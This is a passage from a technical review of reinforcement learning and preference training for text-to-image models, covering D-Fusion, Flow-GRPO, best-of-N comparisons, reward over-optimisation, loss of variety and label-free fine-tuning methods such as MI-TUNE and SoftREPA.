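Like reward models, DPO learns from pairs of images that usually differ in far more than their match to the prompt. Hu, Zhang and Kuang (2025) argue in *D-Fusion* that this is why DPO has had limited success in reducing misalignment. If one picture shows the right objects in a sunny field and the other shows the wrong objects in a dark room, DPO can't separate the effect of the objects on people's choice from the effect of the light.

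D-Fusion builds a closely matched pair from a good and a bad image for the same prompt:

1. The program uses the cross-attention maps of the good image to mark the area that contains the requested objects.
2. It starts a new image from the bad image's starting noise, so the composition and background tend to stay the same.
3. At each step, it replaces part of the information that image regions exchange with one another. In the marked area, this information comes from the good image.
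4. The result should show the requested objects in the bad image's surroundings. DPO then trains on this image as the chosen one and the bad image as the rejected one.

Hu and colleagues tested prompts about actions, attributes and positions, and reported better alignment than with ordinary pairs. The images also worked with DDPO and DPOK. The researchers argue that an image editor couldn't supply such pairs, because an edited image has no record of the denoising steps that training needs. DDPO and D3PO do need that record, but the Diffusion-DPO loss needs only finished images, to which it adds fresh noise, so pairs made with a good editing model should work there too.

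### Flow-GRPO: adding chance to a deterministic sampler

By 2025, many leading open generators were flow models, which normally generate images without any randomness after the starting noise. Each step then has only one possible outcome, so the model can't try alternatives along the way, and there is no bell curve from which to calculate a step's probability. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solved both problems by adding noise to every step:

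> next latent = ordinary flow step − (σ² / 2*t*) × predicted noise × step length + σ × √(step length) × fresh random noise

Here *t* runs from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (finished image). The last term adds randomness, and the middle term removes a little more of the old noise to compensate. With the right balance, the images at each stage have the same overall distribution as before, although an individual image may take a different path. Liu and colleagues found images from the two samplers visually indistinguishable at 40 steps.

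They set σ to 0.7 × √(*t* / (1 − *t*)), which makes the added noise strongest at the start, when the layout is still forming. Reducing the 0.7 to 0.1 left too little variety and slowed learning, while much higher values ruined the images, which then received no reward.

The second half of the name stands for group relative policy optimisation, a method from language models. A raw reward is hard to interpret, since 0.6 may be excellent for a difficult prompt and poor for an easy one. GRPO therefore compares each image only with others for the same prompt. The result is called the advantage:

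> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Liu and colleagues used groups of 24, but four images are enough to show the calculation. For counting prompts, their reward is 1 minus the error in the count divided by the requested number. Suppose the prompt asks for four giraffes:

| Giraffes drawn | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.34 |
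| 5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| 1 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

The mean score is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.28. Training makes the steps that led to the first two images more likely and those that led to the other two less likely. The steps behind the picture with five giraffes become somewhat more likely, even though the picture is wrong, because it scores above the group's average. As the model improves, the average will rise above that score, and training will then make pictures with five giraffes less likely.

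If all the images in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. A prompt that always fails is therefore useless unless the reward gives partial credit, as the counting reward does. Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify trivial differences. With rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51, the last image gets an advantage of 1.73, more than the perfect picture in the table gets. This is harmless if the reward is an exact count, but a difference of 0.01 from a learned reward model may be meaningless.

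The program generates a group, scores it and then maximises this objective, averaged over images and steps:

> min(*ρ* × advantage, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × advantage) − *β* × KL(current model, original model)

The ratio *ρ* is the step's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the program generated the image. The clip function keeps *ρ* within a narrow range. If *ε* is 0.2, for example, raising a good step's probability by more than 20% brings no further benefit in training. This prevents one lucky group from changing the model too much. The KL penalty keeps the model near the original, as in DPOK. Liu and colleagues found that it slowed training but preserved the quality and variety of the images.

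Generating 24 images for every prompt is slow, so Liu and colleagues used 10 steps per image in training and the usual 40 afterwards. The 10-step images had blurred details and shifted colours, but all the images in a group had these flaws, so they could still be compared with one another. Training was more than four times as fast. Reducing the steps to five brought no consistent further gain.

### From 0.63 to 0.95 on GenEval

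Liu and colleagues trained an adapter for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval's own detector as the source of the reward. They generated the training prompts with GenEval's templates, removed any that matched the test prompts, and included more of the kinds that the model found difficult. These are the GenEval scores before and after training:

| Task | Original model | With Flow-GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
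| One object | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Two objects | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Colours | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Two objects with different colours | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |

SANA 1.5 needed 2,048 images per prompt and a judge to reach a similar score, whereas the fine-tuned model needs only one image. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) reproduced the scores to within 0.03 using the adapter that Liu and colleagues released. The position score rose by an especially large amount for a method that leaves the architecture and text encoders unchanged. However, the result shares a weakness with SANA 1.5's, because the same detector guided the training and graded the test.

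Other rewards worked too. For prompts of the form "A sign that says...", the reward was based on how many characters would have to change to turn the rendered text into the requested text. Accuracy by this measure rose from 59% to 92%.

Liu and colleagues also compared Flow-GRPO with three older training methods, using the same group size. They fine-tuned the model on the best image of each group, trained it on all the images weighted by reward, or applied DPO to the best and worst images. They tested each method with images from the fixed original model and with images from a model they updated every 40 steps. Flow-GRPO beat them all by a wide margin, and DPO with images from the updated model came second. Reward weighting didn't improve over time.

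This is the most direct comparison of the methods, but it comes from Flow-GRPO's developers, who had good reason to tune their own method carefully. Flow-GRPO also learns from more of the images in each group of 24. Fine-tuning on the best image uses one, DPO uses two, and GRPO uses every image whose reward differs from the group's average.

### Later variants and DiffusionNFT

DanceGRPO, from about the same time, also adds noise to the sampler of a flow model and compares images in groups. Both methods give every step of an image the same advantage, as *Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out. If a picture has the right number of giraffes, the late steps that only refined their fur get as much credit as the early ones that placed them. That paper proposes optimising groups of consecutive steps together. *OP-GRPO* (2026) aims to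 reduce the computation needed for training by reusing images from earlier versions of the model, with a correction for how much the model has changed since.

DiffusionNFT doesn't need step probabilities. As Bhatnagar explains, it learns on the forward process, which adds noise to a finished image, as in a generator's original training. The method generates images, scores them and adds fresh noise to them. It then trains the network on the ordinary denoising task, towards predictions that would recreate the high-scoring images and away from those that would recreate the low-scoring ones. The training doesn't depend on how the sampler produced the images, so the sampler can stay deterministic.

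DiffusionNFT is therefore closer to reward-weighted fine-tuning than to Flow-GRPO, but it keeps generating new images as the model changes and uses the low-scoring ones as examples of what to avoid. The public DiffusionNFT version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was trained on five rewards, including GenEval's. It doesn't need classifier-free guidance, so generating an image takes half the computation.

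### What developers disclose

Bhatnagar calls reinforcement learning on an automatically checked reward "a common last step" in training text-to-image models. Some developers of open models have described this step publicly. For example, the 2025 technical report on Qwen-Image describes fine-tuning on selected images, then large-scale DPO, and finally a smaller round of GRPO. This order makes sense given the compute required, since GRPO has to generate and score a group of images for every prompt.

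Outsiders can also add this training to a finished open model. Adapters trained with Flow-GRPO on GenEval's reward are publicly available for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, and Bhatnagar tested both. The makers of the leading closed models disclose much less, so outsiders can't tell how much this training contributed to those models' progress.

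## What does training on a reward add, and what does it cost?

Flow-GRPO training raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95. The training may have taught the model to draw scenes it couldn't draw before. Or perhaps the original model could already draw them once in ten or twenty attempts, and training made those successes common. In that case, generating several images with the original model and keeping the best would give much the same result.

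### How many ordinary images is one trained image worth?

Bhatnagar compared the two options on 398 new prompts in GenEval's style. Of these, 258 combine objects that the training reward recognises in harder ways, such as five of one object. The other 140 use everyday objects that the reward's detector doesn't know. The central measure is the exchange rate:

> exchange rate = smallest *N* at which best-of-*N* from the original model is correct as often as one image from the trained model

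An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges accepted it: a vision-language model that answered questions about each part of the prompt, and an object detector combined with GenEval's rules. By this standard, 41.2% of single images from the original model were correct, compared with 68.0% from the trained one. With a perfect picker, which always finds a correct image if the candidates include one, the exchange rate was about 7.5.

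No available method always picks a correct image, so the main test used a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to choose among 16 images. Bhatnagar specified this test in writing before generating any test images. The chosen image was correct for 58.8% of prompts, 9.3 percentage points below the result for a single image from the reward-trained model. At least one of the 16 images was correct for 75.6% of prompts, so the vision-language model often chose a wrong image when a correct one was available. Doubling the number of images to 32 raised the result only to 60.3%.

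Best-of-16 was 9.6 points behind when the detector alone scored the images, but 2.0 points ahead when the vision-language model alone scored them. When people labelled the images without knowing which model had made them, best-of-16 was behind by 5.5 and 6.5 points in two checks with different random images. With a 38-billion-parameter picker, the gap shrank to 2.3 points, which could be due to chance.

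Measured against the human labels, the judges' error rates also differed between the trained model's images and the best-of-16 images. The detector accepted 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of the correct best-of-16 images, probably in part because the model was trained to produce images that a similar detector accepts. The vision-language judge accepted 19% of the trained model's wrong images but 35% of the wrong best-of-16 images. A similar vision-language model had chosen each best-of-16 image from 16 candidates, so the remaining errors tended to be ones such models miss.

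### Most of the advantage is in positions

Of the 398 prompts, 79 ask for a position, such as one object to the left of another. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen base image minus that of one trained image, in percentage points. People judged the images in every row.

| Who chose the base image | No position requested | Position requested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B model, from 16 (first check) | +2.2 | −36.7 |
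| 8B model, from 16 (second check) | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| 38B model, from 16 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| Automatic judges, from 8 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| Automatic judges, from 32 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, from 8 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

For the last row, a labeller checked up to eight base-model images per prompt, stopping at the first correct one. When the prompt didn't specify a position, at least one of the first three images was correct 76.2% of the time, about as often as a single image from the trained model (75.9%). When it did, at least one of the eight images was correct for only 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. Judging the base images one after another may have favoured the base model somewhat, but the other rows show the same pattern.

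The overall gap therefore depends on how many prompts ask for a position. If users rarely ask for one, generating a few extra images with the original model can replace the training, provided someone chooses well among them. The original model was weakest on positions, with a GenEval score of 0.24, and Flow-GRPO also gave this task the largest share of the training prompts, 7 out of every 17.

### Rare successes or new abilities?

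Bhatnagar also compared which prompts each model could solve with up to 128 images per prompt. Both models solved 362 prompts and neither solved 13. The trained model alone solved 20, and the original alone solved 3 (or 5, after the labellers agreed on rules for disputed colours and counts). With 1,024 images per prompt, the original model solved 10 of the 20 that only the trained model had solved. Most of the other 10 combine a position with unusual colours, as in "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

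Even 1,024 failures don't prove that a model can't draw something. If a prompt succeeds once in 500 images on average, 1,024 attempts have an 87% chance of including a success, but if it succeeds once in 5,000, the chance is only 19%. This makes it hard to tell whether training has added a new ability or made a very rare success more common. In practice, most users can't make a thousand attempts at a scene, so training that makes it routine gives them something they couldn't otherwise get.

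Training also improves results on requests that the model didn't practise. Liu and colleagues trained on 60 kinds of object, and the GenEval-style score on 20 other kinds rose from 0.64 to 0.90. After training on counts from two to four, the success rate for five or six objects rose from 13% to 48%. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, trained on one to nine objects and tested on ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time, the model trained with ordinary GRPO 28%, and the model trained with their variant 38%. The trained models must have learned something more general than the training prompts, though the original model could already produce ten objects occasionally.

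The training has most of its effect in the early denoising steps. For 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar used the trained model for the first 8 of 40 steps and the original model for the rest, which kept 89% of the gain. Using the original model first and then the trained one kept only 30%. This fits the large improvement in positions, since the early steps set the layout.

Training multiplied the odds of a correct image by six on average, which would raise a success rate of 10% to 40%. The gains varied widely between prompts and were larger where the original model was weaker. This suggests that training did more than give extra weight to high-reward images by a fixed factor, which should have raised the odds by a similar factor for every prompt. Training mostly makes rare successes common, but some of those successes were so rare that drawing more samples from the original model is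 not a realistic substitute.

### When the original model catches up

The exchange rate compares many images from the ordinary model with one from the trained model, but a user can also generate many images with the trained model. In *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, Wang and Ying (2026) generated 128 images per prompt with each model on GenEval 2, whose prompts are harder than the ones used in training. Qwen3-VL-8B both chose the best image and graded it. The scores are Soft-TIFA geometric means, not percentages of correct images. QUPO is a training method that Wang and Ying propose.

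| Images per prompt | Original model | Flow-GRPO | QUPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 18.0 | 23.5 | 22.9 |
| 4 | 33.7 | 37.3 | 38.4 |
| 16 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 53.3 |
| 32 | 56.8 | 56.6 | 59.6 |
| 128 | 68.5 | 66.6 | 70.0 |

Flow-GRPO's lead disappears at about 32 images, and the original model is ahead after that. The losses are clearest on prompts with nine or ten atoms. Three other training methods showed the same reversal. But the trained models stayed ahead at rendering text, though their lead shrank, and they kept most of their lead when the task was to score well with a preference model.

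Wang and Ying explain the pattern with a formula. They sort a prompt's images from worst to best and let *u* run from 0 to 1 along that ranking. If Δ*Q*(*u*) is the amount by which training raises the score at each point, averaged over prompts, then:

> lead with *N* images = ∫₀¹ Δ*Q*(*u*) × *N* × *u*ᴺ⁻¹ d*u*

When a user generates one image, every part of the quality ranking counts equally. When a user generates 128 and keeps the best, the top 1% of the ranking gets 72% of the weight. Training that improves typical images but makes the very best ones slightly worse will therefore help users who generate one image and hurt those who generate a hundred. QUPO protects the top of the ranking by rewarding an image for how much it would improve the best of a group of 1 to 16, but it does slightly worse on single images.

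Bhatnagar's results for a perfect picker are similar but less extreme. When both models had 32 tries, the trained model's lead only shrank, from 26.8 points to 11.8. GenEval 2's longer prompts may explain the difference. Wang and Ying also had no human labels. They confirmed the reversal by having one vision-language model choose images and another grade them, but Bhatnagar's checks showed that such models can miss the same errors.

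### When training pays for itself

A trained model costs no more to run than the original, at 1.75 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card. Best-of-16 takes 28.7 seconds per prompt, including the picker. Bhatnagar calculates the break-even point for 1,000 GPU-hours of training like this:

> 1,000 × 3,600 seconds / (28.7 − 1.75) seconds per prompt ≈ 134,000 prompts

The owner of Flow-GRPO's code said the actual training took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which doubles the number of prompts needed to offset it to 267,000. A newer method reached the same GenEval score in about 90 hours on faster hardware, which would lower the number to roughly 36,000. Even 267,000 prompts is a small number for a popular service. But these figures assume that the alternative is generating 16 images per prompt. If four were enough, as they are for many prompts that don't specify a position, it would take about 660,000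 prompts to offset 1,000 hours of training.

### Rising scores, worse images

A reward measures only part of what people want, so besides taking computing time, training on it can raise a model's score while making its images worse. This is reward over-optimisation, often called reward hacking. Liu and colleagues measured it by training with and without a penalty for moving away from the original model. They then scored images generated from DrawBench's varied prompts with ImageReward and with DeQA, which rates visible damage such as distorted textures.

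| Training reward | Penalty | Score on the trained task | DeQA | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | – | – | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| Lettering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| Lettering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 |
| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 |

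The GenEval reward does not measure image quality, so a noisy picture with the right objects can get a perfect score. Rewards for lettering can damage images even more. In *Reinforce Adjoint Matching* (2026), training with DiffusionNFT raised the lettering score from 0.56 to 0.96 while ImageReward fell from 0.82 to −0.97.

The kind of damage depends on the reward. Hong, Kao and colleagues (*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained Janus-Pro, a generator that builds images piece by piece, with several rewards. HPSv2, a preference model, led to garish colours and worse matches to the prompt. An object detector led to simple scenes with centred objects. Every reward produced warped shapes, doubled limbs or blends such as a human body with a bear's head.

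Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models detect such artifacts, using 202 pairs of images in which only one image was flawed. HPSv2 scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs, about what chance would give. The object detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Training on a reward that can't detect an extra limb does nothing to discourage the model from drawing one.

### Loss of variety and a shared style

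When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, the images converged on a single style, and different seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The quality scores in the table stayed high, but they rate each image separately and so don't measure variety across images.

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains the convergence with a simple model of competition between styles. A style's share of the images grows at a rate equal to that share multiplied by how far the style's average reward exceeds the overall average. If photographs and paintings each start at 50% and photographs score 0.1 higher, photographs make up 73% of the images after 10 units of training time and 99% after 50. A small difference in reward is therefore enough to eliminate paintings, even though users may want both.

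The penalty slows this loss but doesn't always prevent it. The public Flow-GRPO model was trained with a small penalty. By Bhatnagar's measure, 32 of its images for one prompt contain as much variety as 3.1 clearly different images, compared with 4.3 for the original model. Wang and Ying found a similar drop, from 0.70 to 0.58, in the average perceptual distance between two images for the same prompt. Some variety is naturally lost when a model avoids wrong layouts, but Bhatnagar found that even the correct images became more alike.

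Training on a reward may reduce variety partly because the usual penalty is weakest in the early denoising steps, where the sampler adds the most noise. In the *DiverseGRPO* experiments, the first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the variety. The method therefore applies a stronger constraint early on. It also sorts each prompt's images into groups of similar pictures and gives a larger bonus to those in small groups. If 22 of 24 images look alike, the other two get a bonus more than three times as large. At matched quality, the method increased variety by 13% to 18%. The bonus has to be weighted carefully, since it can also reward images that are unusual because they are bad.

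### The penalty for leaving the original model

The evidence for the penalty is strong. In Liu and colleagues' table, it preserved image quality and barely lowered the final task score. It may also help a model follow unfamiliar prompts. Bhatnagar found that a Flow-GRPO run without the penalty was less accurate on the new prompts and did not outperform best-of-16.

The drawback is slower training. He and colleagues compared runs of 2,000 steps each, all trained with the GenEval reward. HPSv3 is a preference score, and variety is the average distance between image features.

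| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Small penalty | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |

A strong penalty can also keep the model from learning things the original rarely did. In the test with ten objects, a penalty four times as strong as the one in the table cut the success rate from 27% to 9%.

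GARDO, a method from He and colleagues, avoids much of this drawback by penalising only about 10% of the images. It picks those that the training reward ranks much higher than two other reward models do, since such a score is probably a mistake. It also periodically replaces the original model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest. The method needs the additional reward models, and it can't catch a flaw that all the reward models miss.

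### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the images deteriorate. With HPSv2 as the reward, Hong and colleagues saw their measurements start to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. Stopping by then would have avoided the worst damage, but the match to the prompt had already declined, so some damage would still have come with the gains.

Liu and colleagues likewise found that stopping training early couldn't replace the penalty, which allowed both a high reward and good images. Wang and Ying tested earlier versions of two trained models, both with a GenEval score of 0.88. On GenEval 2, these versions beat the original model with one image per prompt, but fell behind it with only four. Early stopping saves computing time, but it gives up some of the reward, and in this test it didn't prevent the loss of the best images.

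### Several rewards at once

Adding a second reward makes it harder for a model to exploit flaws in the first. When Hong and colleagues combined HPSv2 with the object detector, training was steadier and both kinds of score improved moderately. But the images were still oversaturated and had artifacts, which neither reward penalises.

A reward aimed at the missing quality works better. Hong and colleagues used about 200 example images to refine the instructions for a vision-language model that looks for artifacts. The model scored the clean image higher in 80% of their test pairs. Adding its score to HPSv2 and the detector raised an automatic realism rating from 0.48 to 0.58 and the match to the prompt from 0.32 to 0.33, but lowered the beauty rating from 0.60 to 0.52.

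Competing rewards can also slow learning. He and colleagues trained a model on a mix of rewards (80% lettering, 10% beauty and 10% ImageReward), and its lettering improved much more slowly than with the lettering reward alone. This effect may depend on the balance. In *Flow-DPPO* (2026), adding a moderate penalty to several rewards kept the model from exploiting the easier rewards early in training. The final GenEval 2 score rose, and no individual reward ended up lower.

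### Comparing images in pairs

When GRPO divides by the spread of a group's scores, it can magnify trivial differences. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the over-optimisation they saw to this, including oversaturated images with the reward model HPSv2 and unnaturally dark ones with UnifiedReward. They instead have a model compare every pair of images in a group and use each image's share of wins as its reward.

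Pairwise comparisons help because GRPO can otherwise magnify tiny differences in score. If 23 of 24 images have the same score and the last scores slightly higher, GRPO gives the last one an advantage of 4.8. If pairwise comparisons rank all 24 in order, the top image's advantage is only 1.7. Wang, Li and colleagues report less over-optimisation and a gain of 5.8% on their own test of prompt following. But the comparisons still force a ranking on equally good images, and a comparison model biased towards dark pictures would still favour them.

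Pairwise rewards also take more computing, since a group of 24 images has 276 pairs. He and colleagues tried not dividing by the spread, which takes less computing. With the GenEval reward, this raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, far below the original model's 9.70, so exaggerated differences explain only a small part of the damage in that case.

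## Can a model improve without human labels?

Reward models and object detectors learn from human labels, which are expensive and become outdated as generators change. Researchers have therefore tried to improve generators using images the generators made, without collecting new labels.

A model trained without human labels still needs a signal that separates good images from bad ones. This signal can come from the generator's own predictions, a separate captioner or critic, or the part of a combined model that interprets images.

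### Using the generator as its own judge

MI-TUNE, which Wang and colleagues introduced in their 2024 paper on information theory, needs only the generator. It estimates the mutual information between an image and its prompt, a measure of how much the prompt reveals about the image:

> information = average over noise levels of [*κ* × |prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt|²]

The bars mean that the program squares the difference for each number in the latent and adds up the results. The weight *κ* depends only on the noise level. A number that is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it contributes 0.01 × *κ*. Classifier-free guidance amplifies the same difference, so the program already makes both predictions at every step and can calculate the score while it generates the image.

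The formula comes from comparing the distribution of images a model makes with a prompt to the distribution it makes without one. For a perfectly trained model, the mutual information is the KL divergence between these two distributions, averaged over prompts. The divergence is a sum of terms, one for each denoising step. As in DPOK's penalty, each term depends only on the squared distance between two predictions, here the model's predictions with and without the prompt.

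A squared difference is never negative, so the score measures how strongly the prompt steered the image, not whether it did so correctly. An image steered strongly towards a pigeon of the wrong colour could also score highly. Wang and colleagues therefore checked the score against two other measures. They generated 50 images for each of 700 prompts, ranked them by mutual information, and kept the first, 25th and last. They ranked these again with BLIP-VQA, which asks a vision-language model about each part of the prompt, and with a preference model called HPS. The mutual information ranking had an average rank correlation of 0.4 with BLIP-VQA and 0.68 with HPS, which means it agreed with them on the order of a pair of images about 70% and 84% of the time, respectively.

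People also looked at the image each score ranked highest and selected those they liked for their match to the prompt and their appearance. The paper's main figures are 69% for mutual information, 74% for BLIP-VQA and 52% for HPS, but these come from five academics who knew how image generators work. Among 25 people unfamiliar with the technology, mutual information and HPS tied at 40%, behind BLIP-VQA at 56%.

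### Training on the best of fifty

MI-TUNE uses the score to build a training set:

1. For each of 700 prompts in a category, such as colour, the model generates 50 images and scores them.
2. The program keeps the image with the highest score and discards the other 49.
3. It trains an adapter on the 700 remaining images and their prompts with the ordinary denoising loss, using only the noisier half of the noise levels.
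4. It can repeat the process with the improved model, for up to three rounds.

On one A100 graphics card, generating the images takes about 24 hours and training takes 8. The trained model generates images as fast as the original. The table shows the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 on T2I-CompBench. The automatic score is BLIP-VQA, except for positions, which an object detector checks. For the human score, people saw one image from each of eight methods and selected all those that matched the prompt.

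| Category | Automatic, original | Automatic, MI-TUNE | Human, original | Human, MI-TUNE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 49.7 | 65.0 | 29.8% | 46.4% |
| Shape | 42.7 | 50.1 | 11.9% | 25.0% |
| Texture | 50.0 | 65.8 | 40.5% | 53.2% |
| Position | 15.8 | 18.5 | 35.7% | 45.2% |
| Other relations | 66.2 | 67.8 | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| Complex prompts | 50.5 | 54.2 | 29.8% | 46.4% |
| Average | 45.8 | 53.6 | 35.7% | 48.4% |

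Only five people took part in the human test, with 84 answers per category, so the figures for single categories are rough.

The fine-tuning methods DPOK and GORS did less well than MI-TUNE on the same base model. DPOK averaged 48.0 on the automatic score and GORS 47.9, and people selected 38.5% of the images from each. GORS also trains a generator on its own images, but weights them by their BLIP-VQA scores. MI-TUNE's lead is more convincing because BLIP-VQA also supplied most of the test scores, which should have favoured GORS.

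The automatic scores for MI-TUNE are the best found in a search over the number of rounds and the guidance weight. After a single round, its average score was 51.3, about the same as the 51.2 for Attend-and-Excite, which needs no training but makes generation slower. The human votes are stronger evidence for MI-TUNE, because people judged the single-round version and still chose its images more often than those from Attend-and-Excite (48% against 38%).

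It is less clear how much of the gain comes from mutual information itself. When Wang and colleagues used HPS to choose the training images, the colour score was 59.4, compared with 61.6 for one round of MI-TUNE. Keeping the best 7 of 50 images by mutual information gave 59.3, and so did keeping the best of 500. All of these scores are far above the original 49.7, so looser selection or a different selection method achieves most of the improvement.

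One possible reason for the improvement is that the training images were generated with guidance. Training on them could teach the model to follow prompts as if guidance were stronger, even if the images were poorly selected. Training on randomly chosen images instead would show how much the selection adds.

Fine-tuning made images match their prompts more closely but modestly reduced their quality and variety. Average FID on COCO prompts rose from 17.1 to 18.7, and the colour model did worst, at 22.1. Extra rounds improved the match but raised FID further. Lowering the guidance weight after training offset some of the loss of quality and variety, since the fine-tuned model needs less guidance to follow the prompt.

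Wang and colleagues also tried 1,250 prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection of prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion and the images it generated. Training on the collection's images raised the HPS score from 24.0 to 24.4, while training on images selected by MI-TUNE raised it to 25.3. The collection's images came from an older version of Stable Diffusion, which may explain part of the difference.

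### Why positions needed another model's images

For prompts about position, MI-TUNE hardly worked with the generator's own images, raising the score from 15.8 to 15.9 at best. Wang and colleagues got the 18.5 in the table by selecting from images made by the SPRIGHT model, a version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that Chatterjee and colleagues had trained on captions about position. Wang and colleagues concluded that MI-TUNE can strengthen an ability a model already has, but may not be able to create a new one.

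The text encoder may be part of the problem. Stable Diffusion 2.1 uses a CLIP-type encoder, which largely ignores word order. If the text vectors contain little information about which object belongs on the left, the predictions with the prompt won't favour the correct layout, and neither will a score calculated from those predictions. The model would therefore miss these layout errors when scoring its own images.

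Borrowing the images also weakens the claim that the method needs only the generator. A vision-language model wrote SPRIGHT's captions, so the training signal for positions came partly from outside the generator.

### The same idea in newer generators

The formula in MI-TUNE applies to diffusion models. In a follow-up, Wang, Franzese and colleagues (2025), in *RFMI*, derived a version for flow models, whose predictions are called velocities:

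> information = ∫₀¹ average of [*t* / (1 − *t*) × velocity with prompt · (velocity with prompt − velocity without prompt)] d*t*

Here *t* runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (finished image), and the dot means multiplying the two sets of numbers pair by pair and adding the results. The weight *t* / (1 − *t*) grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, which makes a simple estimate unstable. The method therefore samples values of *t* near 1 more often. The team got better results when they used the guided velocity as the "velocity with prompt".

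The method is otherwise the same as in MI-TUNE. The team tested the estimator on artificial data with known mutual information, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They report that the images matched prompts better, with no loss of quality.

SoftREPA, from Lee, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Text to Image in Diffusion Models is Easier Than You Think*, trains on existing captioned pictures instead of the generator's own images. It needs no ratings or votes. The program adds noise to a picture and has the generator predict the noise several times, once with the picture's own caption and once with each of the other captions in the batch. It turns each error into a similarity:

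> *s*(picture, caption) = exp(−prediction error / *τ*)

The number *τ* controls how quickly the similarity falls as the error grows. The similarities then go into the same kind of loss that trained CLIP. Ordinary training only makes the prediction accurate with the right caption, whereas this loss also makes it less accurate with the wrong ones. The paper shows that lowering the loss is closely related to raising the mutual information between pictures and captions.

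SoftREPA leaves the generator frozen and trains extra vectors, totaling fewer than a million numbers, that it places in front of the text vectors in several layers. Generation takes about 1% longer. ImageReward scores rose for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (from 0.18 to 0.33), XL (0.75 to 0.85) and 3 (0.94 to 1.09). FID improved slightly for version 1.5 but worsened for the other two, rising from 31.6 to 36.2 for Stable Diffusion 3.

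On GenEval, Stable Diffusion 3 improved only from 0.68 to 0.70 overall, but the results for individual tasks changed much more:

| Task | Stable Diffusion 3 | With SoftREPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two objects | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Colours | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| Position | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Two objects with different colours | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The counting score fell by almost half. A likely reason is that the generator can usually distinguish the captions in a batch by their objects, without using the number. CLIP's training has the same weakness. Adding captions that differ only in the number might help, as similar pairs did for Su and colleagues' reward model.

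### Captioners and combined models

CoMat, from 2024, uses a captioning model to supply a training signal that the generator lacks. As Kamali and colleagues describe it, CoMat trains the generator to reduce the difference between the prompt and what the captioning model would write about the image. If the prompt is "a cat and a frog" and the image contains only a cat, the captioning model gives the word "frog" a low probability, and training adjusts the generator to raise it. Training works backward from this probability to calculate how to change the generator's weights, as DRaFT does from a reward model's score.

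CoMat can fix only errors that lower the probability the captioner assigns to the prompt. If the captioner assigns "a cat to the left of a dog" the same probability whichever side the cat is on, the generator gets no training signal to move the cat.

Models such as Bagel can both interpret and generate images, so they don't need a separate captioner. RecA, a 2025 method, uses the interpreting part to turn a real picture into vectors, then trains the generating part to rebuild the picture from them. No one has to write a caption, because the original picture shows what the result should look like. The vectors can also preserve details that captions usually omit, such as the background and the exact position of objects.

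*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to use a combined model. With SRUM, the model rewards each of its own images as a whole and object by object. With UniCorn, it invents prompts, generates images from them and judges the results. Both rely on the common assumption that checking an image is easier than making one.

Self-play methods train a generator against its own earlier version, without a judge. Pictures from an existing collection serve as the good examples, and the earlier version's images serve as the bad ones. This avoids human votes but requires a collection of good pictures that match their captions, and the generator has little left to learn once its images are hard to distinguish from those in the collection.

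### Learning from a critic's revised prompt

A critic can say what is wrong with an image, but "there should be two cups" doesn't tell the generator how to change its predictions. UniEvo-VL turns the criticism into a training target by having the generator learn from a copy of itself that gets a better prompt:

1. The generator draws an image from the user's prompt, for example "two red cups".
2. A fixed vision-language model checks the image. If it finds three cups, it writes a revised prompt that stresses exactly two. If the image is correct, the program skips it.
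3. In one version of the method, the generator then draws a new image from the revised prompt and the same starting noise. The program keeps the revised prompt only if the critic accepts the new image.
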